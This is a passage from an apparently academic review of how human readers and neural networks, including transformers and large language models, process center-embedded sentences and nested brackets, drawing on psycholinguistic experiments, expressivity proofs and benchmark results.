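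Computational linguists have a simpler count from left-corner parsing. A left-corner parser starts building a phrase as soon as it has the phrase's first part, predicts the rest, and keeps unfinished fragments on a stack. After "the dog chased", the stack holds one fragment, a sentence that still needs an object. "The cat that killed" extends that fragment at its right edge, so the stack still holds only one, however long the sentence grows this way. In the rat sentence, "the cat" starts a clause that has to end before the parser can return to the rat, so the stack has to hold a second fragment, and "the dog" adds a third.

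Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2018) state in *Depth-bounding is effective* that each center embedding needs one extra stack element. In their example, "for parts the plant built to fail was awful", the parser adds an element at each of the first three words. Counting stack elements explains why nested clauses are harder to process than right-branching ones, but not why a nested clause is easier when its subject is "I" than when it is "the dog".

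Jin and colleagues used the count in a program that learns grammars from plain text. The program first forms rules without a depth limit, then derives a version that can't build structures beyond a set depth. The limit made the resulting parser more accurate because it left the program fewer possible structures to search. At least in software, then, a tight limit on memory can help a learner find rules that don't depend on depth.

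Neither way of counting depends on whether the reader's grammar is unlimited. A reader whose rules stopped at depth five would have the same difficulty at depth two as one whose rules had no limit.

### The missing verb

"The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" is grammatical, but "the patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack" is not, because "the nurse" has no verb. Gibson and Thomas (1999) found that English speakers rated incomplete sentences like the second just as acceptable as complete ones. Their participants filled in a questionnaire and, as Hardt notes, could reread the sentences despite instructions not to. When Christiansen repeated the test without letting people reread, they rated the incomplete sentences more acceptable than the complete ones.

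Gibson and Thomas proposed that readers waiting for three verbs forget the middle one, which also has the highest linking cost in the table above. A reader who expects only two verbs won't notice that a third is missing, and may stumble if it appears.

*Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses* (Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth, 2016) describes five earlier experiments by Vasishth and others. English speakers read the complete sentences more slowly than the incomplete ones, but German speakers reading German slowed down when a verb was missing. This difference is evidence against a general limit on memory as the cause, since such a limit should affect speakers of every language.

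German punctuation might explain the difference, since German requires commas around relative clauses and readers could count them. Frank and colleagues tested Dutch, which has similar word order but doesn't require the commas. They analysed data from 24 Dutch speakers, who read the noun after the last verb about 13% more slowly when the middle verb was missing. This modest effect was in the same direction as in German, though its 95% interval just included zero.

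They then gave English sentences to 39 German speakers and 22 other Dutch speakers. Both groups behaved like English speakers. At the first word after the verbs, the German group was about 8% slower on the complete sentences and the Dutch group about 27% slower. If speaking German or Dutch had taught people to hold more nouns in memory, they should have been able to do so in English too. Any extra fatigue from reading in a second language wouldn't explain why native English speakers show the same illusion. The Dutch group, who were students of English, also showed a stronger illusion than the German group, who knew less English.

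Frank and colleagues think readers rely on the typical word order of the language they are reading. Subordinate clauses in German and Dutch end in verbs, so readers often see several verbs in a row, whereas three in a row are very rare in English. A recurrent network trained on more than ten million Dutch and English sentences behaved similarly. Its surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is, was higher after a missing verb in Dutch (4.40 against 3.49 for complete sentences) but lower in English (2.15 against 2.46). The researchers think the human difficulty in English begins one word earlier than the network's clearest effect, so the fit isn't perfect.

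The comparison has a weakness: the Dutch sentences used clauses like "who frightened the daughter", while the English ones used clauses like "who the daughter frightened", which are generally harder. Frank and colleagues answer that readers had to hold the same number of nouns in memory in both languages. Even so, the results make it hard to maintain that a fixed memory limit, identical in every language, explains how people fail, and what people have read also matters.

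### Networks without a built-in grammar

In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999), Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater had already asked whether experience could explain human limits on processing nested clauses without an unlimited grammar. They used simple recurrent networks, whose internal units combine the current word with a copy of their previous activity. These networks learn to predict the next word without being given phrase-structure rules or a stack.

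Christiansen and Chater trained these networks on simple artificial languages that included right-branching, nested and crossed patterns. In a crossed pattern, the first noun goes with the first verb, the second noun with the second verb, and so on. Dutch uses crossed patterns where German uses nested ones. Like people, the networks did worse on nested and crossed patterns than on right-branching ones, and they also matched people on the relative difficulty of nesting and crossing. After three nouns and two verbs, a trained network favoured an ungrammatical ending that left out the third verb.

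*Revisiting processing complexity of nested and cross-serial dependencies* (Yadav, Frank and colleagues, 2025) confirmed an older finding that people understand the crossed Dutch structure more easily than the nested German one. This makes the match on crossing important, because we would expect the opposite from a stack, which returns the last item first and so handles nesting more easily than crossing.

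Christiansen and Chater also compared the networks' internal activity before and after training, and showed that a trained network could both process and generate nested sentences. They concluded that people's limited performance can be explained without a mental grammar that allows unlimited nesting.

The networks had neither an explicit limit nor an explicit unlimited grammar, yet they also got steadily worse as nesting deepened. A similar decline in people is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a hidden unlimited rule. The simulations don't show that people process nested clauses as the networks do, because the languages were artificial and the networks' results matched people's only qualitatively.

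In their 2015 paper, Christiansen and Chater also argue from variation. Adults with more education understand complex sentences better, training helps both young children and adults with single embeddings, and the same construction can be harder in one language than in another. A fixed biological limit on an unlimited grammar doesn't predict this. A defender of the grammar can reply that practice makes a rule easier to use. Someone who multiplies every day can multiply longer numbers in their head than someone who learned the same method and never used it. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the limit on performance isn't fixed, and it makes the theory harder to refute.

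A stronger reply questions whether the networks really lacked a general procedure. *Processing of nested and cross-serial dependencies* (2011) examined simple recurrent networks trained to repeat strings forwards or backwards, and found evidence that they store a string much as one might store it in the digits of a single number. For backwards recall, the idealised method works like this:

- To store a 0 or 1, add it to the current number and halve the result.
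- To recall, double the number. If the result is 1 or more, the digit was 1, and the 1 is subtracted before going on. Otherwise the digit was 0.

If the value starts at 0, storing the digits 1, 1, 0 changes it to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.375. Doubling 0.375 gives 0.75, so the first digit recalled is 0. Doubling again gives 1.5, so the next digit is 1, which leaves 0.5. Doubling once more gives 1, so the last digit is also 1. The digits come back in reverse order, as they would from a stack, and recalling each one removes it.

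Neither step depends on depth. But after ten digits the network has to distinguish numbers less than a thousandth apart, so a little noise is enough to destroy the oldest digits. Such a network carries out a general procedure, and its precision serves as its memory. The 1999 networks had a different task, so this doesn't prove that they used the same method. Still, a network without an explicit grammar can contain something close to a stack, so showing that nobody built one in doesn't settle the question.

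The two sides also disagree about why the networks are limited. Adding internal units beyond a certain number did not help the networks process nested patterns better, and Christiansen and Chater took this to mean that the limit comes from the architecture. *Processing of nested and cross-serial dependencies* suggests the training method as another possible cause, because Siegelmann and Sontag had proved that recurrent networks with suitable hand-set weights can simulate any Turing machine. The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, so it doesn't extend to noisy networks, but it still makes a trained network's failure poor evidence about what every network of that type could do.

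### Why the same failures fit more than one account

Researchers often study how performance declines to learn what kind of rule lies behind a limit. Larkin and Burns found a smooth decline for digits. The share of recalled items in correct pairs fell from 95% to 84%, 72% and 57% as lists grew from four items to ten. For sentences, the share fell from 87% to 55%, 52% and 51%. Almost all of that drop came between one embedding and two, after which students were close to the one correct pair that random matching would give. Larkin and Burns argue that the rate of decline is similar across materials, but this is difficult to judge when scores are so close to chance.

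Even a clear result would not show whether people use a general procedure or a bounded heuristic. The three-slot stack and the depth-three table both fail suddenly. A noisy stack fails gradually, and so does a learner with a separate rule for each depth and less practice at the deeper ones.

Which link breaks is somewhat more revealing. In the pairing task, students did best with the outermost and innermost pairs and worst with those in between, which agrees with the missing-verb illusion. A plain stack with two slots wouldn't produce this pattern, because a third noun would either not be stored or replace the oldest noun, not the middle one. The number-coding stack would also lose the oldest noun first. The human pattern therefore counts against these two kinds of memory, but not against general rules that work with some other kind. Gibson's linking costs predict trouble at the middle verb,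 but there are other possible explanations. People tend to remember the ends of any list better than its middle, and a learner who has rarely seen three verbs in a row would drop one even without any structural memory. Later work on Italian looked for the same kind of selective failure in people and in a network.

Practice has helped in some experiments but not in others. Larkin and Burns saw no improvement over 60 trials, and Frank and colleagues found no sign that the missing-verb illusion weakened as readers saw a growing number of complete sentences. Craun and Freedle found a much larger improvement than later summaries of their work suggest. Readers who first saw specially constructed nested sentences did significantly better on more complex ones, and many got perfect scores. Readers who had not seen them scored close to the minimum.

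The aids were examples, so they may have taught the structure rather than provided extra memory. Improvement after practice could mean that people use an existing rule more efficiently or that they have learned a new pattern for that depth. A better experiment would train people only at depth two and then test them at depth three. Immediate improvement at depth three would be evidence for a general rule, although it could also come from a puzzle-solving method people worked out during training.

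Meaning helps people a little when they match nouns with verbs in nested clauses. At two embeddings, the students in Larkin and Burns's experiment made about 0.6 more correct pairs when the verbs suited some nouns better than others. The benefit was not reliable at other depths, and it disappeared when students heard the same nouns and verbs without the sentence around them. Christiansen and Chater also report only small gains from such cues in their review. Weckerly and Elman, who modelled these sentences with a neural network in *A PDP Approach to Processing Center-Embedded Sentences*, also start from evidence that the difficulty can be reduced.

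Plausible meanings would help a reader who ignores grammar and guesses that dogs chase cats. They would also help a reader who knows the rule but forgets which noun goes with which verb and falls back on plausibility. Sentences in which grammar and plausibility conflict, such as "the cat the dog the mouse chased bit fled", can show which one people follow at each depth. But they probably can't distinguish someone with a general rule and a small memory from someone whose rules cover only depth one, because both should show much the same pattern, following the grammar at depth one and relying more on plausibility as nesting deepens.

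## What theory says a network of fixed depth can compute

People's errors on nested clauses could come from either an unlimited rule with a small memory or a set of bounded rules. Researchers know an artificial network's architecture exactly, so they can prove which procedures it can implement.

A transformer has the same number of layers however long the string is. Each step of the stack program needs the result of the one before, so a twelve-layer network that carried out one step per layer could process only twelve symbols. Theorists have proved that fixed depth does impose some limits of this kind, but also that many step-by-step processes can be reorganised into a few rounds without any loss of accuracy.

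### Limits on unbounded nesting

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved limits for two tasks: deciding whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even (parity), and recognising correctly nested brackets of any depth.

The stronger result concerns hard attention, a simplified version in which each head copies information only from the position with the highest score. Hahn shows that for any hard-attention transformer and a very long string, an adversary can fix a small share of the symbols, say 10%, so that the output depends on only a constant number of the remaining ones. In the proof, the adversary starts with the first layer and picks symbols that get the highest scores from many heads at once, so those heads take no information from elsewhere. Each result of the first layer then depends on only a few symbols, and the adversary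 can do the same with the next layer.

The network therefore can't compute parity, because flipping an ignored bit changes the correct answer but not the network's answer. For brackets, the adversary makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing ones. The middle still determines whether the whole string is correct, but the network ignores nearly all of it, so it gets some strings wrong. The proof holds even with one kind of bracket, and for weights of any size and numbers of any precision.

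Transformers can match counts in some cases. Hahn describes a hard-attention transformer that recognises any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. One head finds the end of the string, and another checks for a b in the first half or an a in the second. One misplaced letter is enough to reject the string, whereas a few symbols in the middle of a long bracket string usually don't show whether the brackets balance.

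Hahn's result is weaker for real transformers, which use soft attention, where each head takes a weighted average over many positions. Replacing one earlier symbol in a string of length n changes the activation used for the final prediction by at most a constant divided by n. As strings get longer, the network's predictions for two strings that differ in one symbol become nearly identical. Its predictions approach chance on parity and stay measurably worse than the best possible on strings with two kinds of bracket.

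This limits the network's confidence, not its accuracy. A network that gave the right answer a probability of 50.1% every time would be perfectly accurate. Hahn notes that ruling out perfect accuracy on a related task, evaluating logical formulas, would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. The argument also assumes that the network's operations are smooth, so that a small change in input can't cause an arbitrarily large change in output.

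Both results concern sufficiently long strings. For any maximum length, some transformer makes no mistakes up to that length, but a longer maximum requires more layers and heads, or larger weights. The proofs therefore don't show that a particular network will fail at depth three, or at any other depth a researcher is likely to try.

### Exact solutions for bounded nesting

Limiting the nesting depth bounds the memory a recurrent network needs. Hewitt and colleagues worked out the minimum for Dyck-(k,m), the language of balanced brackets with k kinds of bracket and at most m open at once. The network has to distinguish all k^m possible lists of m open brackets. Since d units with p bits each have 2^(dp) states, d must be at least m·log₂(k)/p. With eight kinds of bracket and a depth limit of ten, there are 8^10 = 2^30 lists, so the network needs at least 30 bits. This minimum applies to any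 recurrent method, even one that can do unlimited computation at each symbol.

Their LSTM construction uses 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units, which is within a constant factor of this minimum. In this example it uses 80 units, and each further level of depth adds eight.

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives two constructions for transformers. One does the crossing-out in parallel. In every layer, each unmatched bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. If the two form a pair, the network marks them as matched when they are the same kind and records an error when they are not. On `([{}])`, the first layer matches the curly brackets, the second the square ones and the third the round ones. A final layer checks that no unmatched brackets remain. A string of depth D needs D + 1 layers regardless of its length, because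 the network can match side-by-side pairs in the same layer.

The D matching layers are identical, and none of them refers to depth. Like the three-slot stack, this network therefore has a general rule and a limited resource, but the resource is layers instead of memory slots. Adding another copy of the layer would extend the network's range by one level. The construction uses hard attention and is consistent with Hahn's proof, since unlimited nesting would require unlimited layers.

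The other construction has only two layers, whatever the depth limit. In the first layer, a head takes an equally weighted average over every symbol so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. This average is the current depth divided by the position, and the rest of the layer turns it into a code for the depth alone. The second layer attends to the latest opening bracket with the same depth code as the current position, which is always the innermost open bracket. After `([{}`, the depths so far are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The latest opening bracket at depth 2 is the square one, so the next closing bracket has to be square.

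This network's weights depend on the depth limit D, because the formula for the depth code includes it. Yao and colleagues add that the method can be extended to unlimited depth under extra conditions, such as giving the network the length of the string, although training might not find that solution. Hahn's limit on soft attention doesn't apply to the extension because it uses layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales each token's list of numbers. Layer normalization can magnify tiny differences by an amount that grows with the length of the string, which violates the smoothness assumption behind Hahn's limit.

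Both constructions need numerical precision that grows with the length of the input. A string of n symbols requires about log₂ n bits, or roughly 10 bits for a thousand symbols and 20 for a million. Yao and colleagues prove that slower growth is not enough for any hard-attention network, even when strings are nested only two levels deep. A hard-attention network with fixed precision therefore has a length limit even on shallow strings, though that limit may be very large.

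They also trained transformers on eight kinds of bracket with a depth limit of ten. The training strings had up to 700 symbols, and the test strings up to 1,400. With two or more layers, the networks were nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer strings, they stayed nearly perfect only if the input gave each position as a single steadily increasing number. Networks with either of the two standard position encodings failed. The architecture and task were otherwise the same, so the position encoding, which has nothing to do with brackets, determined whether the learned method extended to longer strings.

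### Shortcuts through a step-by-step process

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, extended the question from brackets to any process with a fixed, finite number of states. A semiautomaton consists of a set of states Q, a set of input symbols Σ and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

The thirteen-row bracket table, with its missing entries filled in, is an example of a semiautomaton. Simulating one means giving the correct state after every symbol.

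A shortcut is a series of networks, one for each input length T, that simulate the semiautomaton exactly and grow in depth more slowly than T. Liu and colleagues look for shortcuts of reasonable width. Without a limit on width, a shallow network could store the answer for every input, which would take more than 10^30 entries for strings of 100 bits.

Parity is the simplest case. The state is 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd, so a one flips the state and a zero keeps it. There are several ways to process the string 1, 0, 1, 1:

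- **Flipping a bit at each step.** The state starts at 0 and becomes 1, 1, 0 and 1. This takes four steps, one after another.
- **Composing pairs in a tree.** The symbols are treated as the instructions flip, keep, flip, flip. "Flip, then keep" amounts to flip, and "flip, then flip" amounts to keep. Combining those two results gives "flip, then keep", which is flip. Applied to the starting state 0, it gives 1. This takes two rounds, and a string of 1,024 symbols would take ten.
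- **Counting, then taking the remainder.** There are three ones, and 3 divided by 2 leaves 1. The running counts 1, 1, 2, 3 leave remainders 1, 1, 0, 1, so this method also gives every intermediate state. A transformer can do it in one layer, with attention to add up the ones and an MLP to find the remainders.

The tree method works for every semiautomaton. A network can summarise any stretch of input with a list that gives the final state for each possible starting state, and it can combine the lists for neighbouring stretches without knowing the current state. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that a transformer can simulate any semiautomaton with depth proportional to log T and a width that depends only on the number of states.

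Many semiautomata, those called solvable, need even fewer layers: they can be simulated with a depth that doesn't depend on T. The proof uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes that such automata can be built from two kinds of parts, counters that wrap around, as in parity, and memories that hold the last value written to them. One transformer layer can handle either kind, and the number of parts depends only on the automaton. However, the width needed can grow exponentially or faster with the number of states.

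Tracking a ball under one of four cups as somebody rearranges them is a solvable problem in this sense, but with five cups it isn't. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of constant depth, reasonable width and logarithmic precision can simulate a non-solvable automaton on long enough inputs, unless two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. TC⁰ circuits have constant depth and gates that can take a majority vote over many inputs, while NC¹ circuits have simpler gates but a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Theorists expect the two classes to differ but have not proved it.

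Some processes need fewer layers than the general theorem suggests. In a "gridworld", a marker moves left or right along a line of n squares, and a move into a wall has no effect. The marker's final square can be found by finding the last time it was at a wall and counting from there. For example, on squares 0 to 3, starting at 0, the moves right, right, right, right, left, left take the marker to the wall at 3 and then back to 1. Adding up all the moves would give 2, because the fourth move hit the wall but would still be counted. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for any number of squares n and any number of moves T, provided the network can take the maximum of a set of values. They describe this as a generalisation of Yao and colleagues' two-layer method, where nesting depth goes up and down in much the same way as the marker's position.

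A shallow network can therefore be exactly right, so having few layers is no evidence that it uses a heuristic. But a shortcut isn't necessarily a general procedure, because the definition allows a different network for each length. In the counting method for parity, a standard MLP can't compute remainders for all numbers, so it has to store them up to T, and its width grows with T. A network built for length 100 contains a table of remainders for counts from 0 to 100, and nothing guarantees that it is correct for 101. Units with a periodic activation, such as sine, would remove the need for the table. Whether the counting network carries out a general procedure thus depends on how it computes the remainder in its final step.

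### What happened when networks learned shortcuts

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata. The inputs were random sequences of 100 symbols, and the training data gave the correct state after every symbol. For each semiautomaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences. There were far too many possible sequences for the networks to have memorised them.

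Shallow bracket and gridworld problems needed one or two layers, while tracking all the rearrangements of five objects needed thirteen. The lower bound applies to networks whose depth stays fixed as inputs grow, so this success doesn't contradict it. At length 100, the tree method needs only about seven rounds. Training was also unreliable, with the best two-layer network for parity reaching 99.8% accuracy but the median run reaching only 83%.

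In training on parity, each symbol had an even chance of being a one, so inputs with more than 70 ones almost never occurred. The networks' accuracy fell when the researchers changed the share of ones, and the errors appeared at counts that were rare in training. This is fairly good evidence that the networks were counting ones and had learned remainders only for counts common in training, since neither flipping a bit nor composing pairs in a tree involves a count.

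Accuracy also dropped sharply on brackets and parity when sequences were longer than those in training. Unfamiliar positions were only part of the cause. When the researchers randomly shifted positions during training, so that training covered every position value used in the test, the network did better on long inputs but still made errors. LSTMs trained on the same tasks kept perfect accuracy.

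The researchers then trained transformers to write the state after each symbol and to give more weight to recent tokens. Such a model needs only the last state it wrote and the next input symbol, so it can use the same rule at every step. These models learned step-by-step solutions and stayed perfectly accurate when the sequences were longer or had a different share of ones.

Writing down intermediate states helps the models much as paper helps a person multiply, but the researchers also taught the models how to use these notes. The result shows that a transformer can learn the step-by-step rule when training encourages it. It does not show that the single-pass networks already contained the rule and only lacked somewhere to write.

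### Competing theories of what transformers can do

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories with the behaviour of trained networks on 19 tasks. Each theory replaces the transformer with a simpler model and classifies tasks as easy or hard for that model. Six of the theories apply to brackets, and they agree when the nesting depth is bounded but disagree when it isn't.

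| Bracket task | Theories that predict "easy" | Theories that predict "hard" | Trained and tested at the same size | Trained on short strings, tested on long ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two kinds, bounded depth | all six | none | solved at every size, up to 256 pairs | not solved |
| One kind, unbounded depth | TC⁰, C-RASP, MPC | star-free, AC⁰, BAPO | solved up to 64 pairs | solved by one run |
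| Two kinds, unbounded depth | TC⁰, MPC | star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP, BAPO | solved up to 64 pairs | not solved |

The disagreements come from what each theory leaves out. The star-free and AC⁰ theories assume hard attention, so their models can't count over a whole string. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count how many earlier positions meet some condition. Counting is enough to check that one kind of bracket balances, because the program only has to check that closings never outnumber openings and that the totals match at the end. With two kinds and no depth limit, the program also has to identify the kind of the innermost open bracket, which C-RASP can't do.

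BAPO limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of an input to the later part, and unlimited nesting exceeds any fixed limit. MPC is very permissive because it models the positions as computers that exchange messages and can do any amount of work between exchanges. TC⁰ is also permissive, so classifying a task as easy under it means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

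In their experiments, Altabaa and colleagues tested whether networks could list, after each bracket, every token that could legally come next. They counted a string as correct only if every list was right, and a task as solved at a given size if at least one run got 90% of the strings right. For the test on longer strings, they trained networks on strings of 8 to 32 bracket pairs and tested them on strings of up to 256 pairs. They tried 27 combinations of network size and position encoding, with five runs each.

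For one kind of bracket with unbounded depth, only one of those 135 runs succeeded at every length. It used no position encoding apart from a marker at the start of the string. This task has a simple C-RASP program, so the success is consistent with that theory, but training rarely found such a solution.

The failures on bounded nesting are more surprising, since the task is easy according to all six theories and Yao and colleagues' networks handled longer strings almost perfectly. But Yao and colleagues scored only the closing brackets, tested strings at most twice as long as the training strings, and used a position encoding that was not among the nine in the later study. The results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that success on longer strings depends heavily on details the theories don't cover.

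Parity shows that a network can fail to learn a function it can represent. Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, although only 256 such strings exist. The networks got only 50 to 59% of a sample of those training examples right, even though a one-layer solution exists. Liu and colleagues' networks had earlier learned parity on strings of 100 bits. Liu's training data labelled the state after every symbol, whereas Altabaa's labelled only the final answer, and that difference probably explains much of the failure. Theories that classify parity as hard because transformers can't represent it predicted the failure, but their explanation is wrong here because the networks could have represented the solution.

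Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large language models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without letting them reason in writing before they answered. None solved a bracket task at 128 pairs. When allowed to reason, GPT-5 solved most of the other tasks at that size but still failed on brackets. The researchers suspect the answer format, which required a list of legal tokens for each of 257 prefixes. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether these models can track nesting, and newer models may do better.

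### From possible solutions to the learned one

None of these theorems shows what solution a particular network has learned. Training may not find an exact solution even when one exists, and a proof that every network of some type must eventually fail doesn't show what rule a network follows before then. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their trained networks use the constructions in their proofs. But in gridworld networks, they found some heads that spread their attention evenly, as counting requires, and others that focused on the last visit to a wall. They could interpret only a few simple networks this way.

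The constructions help researchers decide what to look for because they should fail on different inputs. A network that crosses out one level of brackets per layer should fail when the nesting is deeper than its layers allow, whatever the length of the string. A network that computes depth from an average should have trouble with very long strings, even shallow ones, because the averages for neighbouring depths get closer together as the string grows. If it learned codes only for the depths in its training data, it should also fail at unfamiliar depths. Researchers can test for these error patterns and then check the network's attention. Trained bracket models sometimes show the attention pattern that the two-layer construction needs.

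## Behavioural tests of language models on nested sentences

Ordinary text contains many sentences with one nested clause but almost none with four. A language model trained on such text that correctly answers questions about sentences with four nested clauses has gone well beyond its usual input, but it may be using a rule that happens to work on that test. Researchers therefore change the sentences or the questions so that particular rules give wrong answers.

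### Greater depth and a positional trick

In November and December 2024, Hardt tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. A program filled a template with random nouns and verbs to make sentences such as "the teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy", which has depth two. The question "who saw who?" was about the deepest clause, so the correct answer was "the driver saw the student". Each setting used 200 sentences, and only exact answers counted as correct. Some prompts also contained solved examples, always at the same depth as the test sentence.

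Without examples, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 100% at depth one to 19.5% at depth four. With five examples, its accuracy at depth four was 84.5%.

A simple rule can produce that result by treating the last noun before the verb as its subject and the noun before that as its object. In the sentence above, the last two nouns before "saw" are "driver" and "student", so the rule gives the right answer. It works at every depth because the deepest clause's verb always comes immediately after the last noun. A model that followed this rule would never have to remember an unfinished clause.

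Hardt made this rule fail by asking about the clause just outside the innermost one. Using the two nearest nouns to answer "who hit who?" gives "the driver hit the student", but the correct answer is "the student hit the teacher". A model could still succeed by skipping a fixed number of words, so Hardt also mixed noun phrases of two and three words, such as "the driver" and "the happy teacher". The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

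| Clause in question | Examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest | 0 | 100% | 50% | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| Deepest | 5 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 84.5% |
| Next one out | 0 | – | 16.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Next one out | 5 | – | 90.5% | 98% | 41% |
| Next one out | 25 | – | 99.5% | 100% | 84% |
| Next one out, mixed phrase lengths | 5 | – | 99.5% | 74% | 26% |
| Next one out, mixed phrase lengths | 20 | – | 87% | 99% | 60% |

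These changes rule out the possibility that a model answers by counting words, but it could still be counting nouns. In Hardt's template, the subject of the clause just outside the innermost one is always the second-to-last noun, and its object is the third-to-last, regardless of depth or phrase length. A model could learn that pattern from a few solved examples.

GPT-4's errors also suggest that it had only part of a rule. Hardt classified ten errors at each depth from two to four, all from questions about the deepest clause asked without examples. In 28 of the 30, GPT-4 named the correct subject but the wrong object. The subject is next to the verb, so it is easier to find by position than the object.

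In a further test, GPT-4 judged whether sentences were grammatical. Half of them lacked a verb. People often miss this omission, probably because their memory of the earlier words is imperfect, as *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026) describes. GPT-4 did no better than chance with five examples or none. With ten, it got 83.5% right at depth two, 66.5% at depth three and 59% at depth four. But counting would be enough for this test too, since a complete sentence of this type has as many verbs as nouns. Altabaa and colleagues avoided such judgments for brackets because they found it hard to design incorrect strings that a network could not reject without tracking the nesting.

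One more positional rule would pass all of Hardt's tests. Every noun in these sentences comes before every verb, as in a bracket string like `([{}])`, where all the brackets open before any closes. A model can pair the first verb with the last noun, the second verb with the second-to-last noun, and so on. This mirror rule is correct at any depth for such sentences, but it fails on "the rat that the cat that slept chased escaped". The cat both slept and chased the rat, but the mirror rule pairs "chased" with the rat. A stack would handle both types of sentence. Sentences that mix the two types would therefore make a stronger test than adding depth, but the larger datasets described below also put all the nouns first.

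### Taking away help from meaning

The word meanings in Hardt's sentences give few clues about who did what, since a driver can see a student as easily as a student can see a driver. In ordinary sentences, a reader can often guess this from general knowledge, such as that dogs chase cats.

Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, used verb meanings to test whether models track word order. They compared sentences like "the letter that the teacher wrote arrived" with versions that swap the verbs, like "the letter that the teacher arrived wrote". Both versions contain the same words, so a model that only matched verbs to the nouns present would assign them equal probability. A transformer and two LSTMs gave the swapped order higher surprisal, which suggests that they linked each verb to its own subject, at least in these sentences, which had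 only one nested clause.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) extended the comparison to depth six with a test called CenterBench. It has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences, and half of the sentences are plausible and half implausible. To make the implausible ones, a program gave each noun a verb that normally goes with the next noun in the sentence, as in "the bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". Grammatically, the train pedaled, the airplane whistled and the bicycle taxied, so a reader who matched nouns to verbs by meaning would get all three wrong.

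The test includes six questions about every noun, so a rule that covers only the deepest clause isn't enough to answer them all. The easiest questions are about what something did or who acted on it. Others are about how many things the sentence mentions, what "the entity that was startled" did, or what chain of events led to an action.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 (late 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). When the models answered without extended written reasoning, their accuracy fell from about 80% at nesting depth one to between 24% and 52% at depth six. The plausibility of the sentences made little difference at depths one and two. At greater depths, the models did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, and the average gap grew to just over nine percentage points at depth six.

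The study also reports median gaps of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. Each is the median of 36 gaps, one for every combination of six depths and six question types. These medians are much larger than the overall effect. Averaging Claude's published scores over all depths and levels of difficulty gives a gap of about eight points. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the median uses the size of each gap regardless of its direction.

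Almost all of Claude's accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences comes from the easy questions. At depth six, it answered 80.9% of these correctly for plausible sentences and 43% for implausible ones, while its gaps on medium and hard questions were under three points. Its 43% accuracy on implausible sentences shows that it made some use of word order, since a model that relied only on meaning would have got nearly all of those answers wrong.

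The three models sometimes did worse on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. When asked about the consequences of something's involvement, they averaged 14.8% and 20.4% respectively. Madhusudan and colleagues think familiar associations distracted the models from the actual chain of events. But the models also scored low on implausible sentences, so most of their failures had some other cause.

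The plausible and implausible sentences share a clause pattern, but they also differ in their words, not just their meaning. The implausible examples contain many two-word verbs, such as "whistled at" and "pedaled past", which make it harder to see where one verb ends and the next begins in a row of six or seven. Madhusudan and colleagues argue that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. That is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the extra difficulty of two-word verbs.

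The human comparison is too small to show whether people use meaning differently. Three people answered six questions about each of eight sentences, for a total of 24 people. On plausible sentences, their accuracy was 83% at depth one, 67% at depth two, 39% at depth three and 72% at depth four. Each figure comes from eighteen answers about a single sentence, so the higher accuracy at depth four than at depth three probably reflects the choice of sentence.

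### Whether a plausibility effect shows that structure is missing

Madhusudan and colleagues interpret the growing gap as marking the point where models switch from using structure to using meaning. They argue that a model that built the correct structure should do equally well on both kinds of sentence. This doesn't follow, because people can understand "the cocktail blended the bartender" when they have time, but are more likely to take it to mean "the bartender blended the cocktail" when they are busy with something else.

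Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested whether models behave the same way. They inserted sums between the words of a sentence and asked the model to solve the sums and answer a question about the sentence. In a control condition, the model saw the same text but ignored the sums. Before analysing the results, they excluded every construction that a model could not reliably understand without the sums.

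GPT-4o (2024), o3-mini and o4-mini (both 2025) relied more on plausibility when they had to do the sums, although o3-mini and o4-mini remained close to perfect. Fourteen people showed a similar trend, with the gap between plausible and implausible sentences growing from 2.5 to 6.4 points. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, did about as badly when they could ignore the sums as when they had to do them, so clutter in the text may explain their errors.

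The results show that a system can use grammar reliably in easy conditions and still fall back on meaning when the task gets harder, although these sentences weren't nested. So, as with human readers, a growing plausibility gap could come from either a general rule with too few resources or rules that stop at depth two. CenterBench shows where the models' answers stop following the grammar, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

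### Separating depth from length

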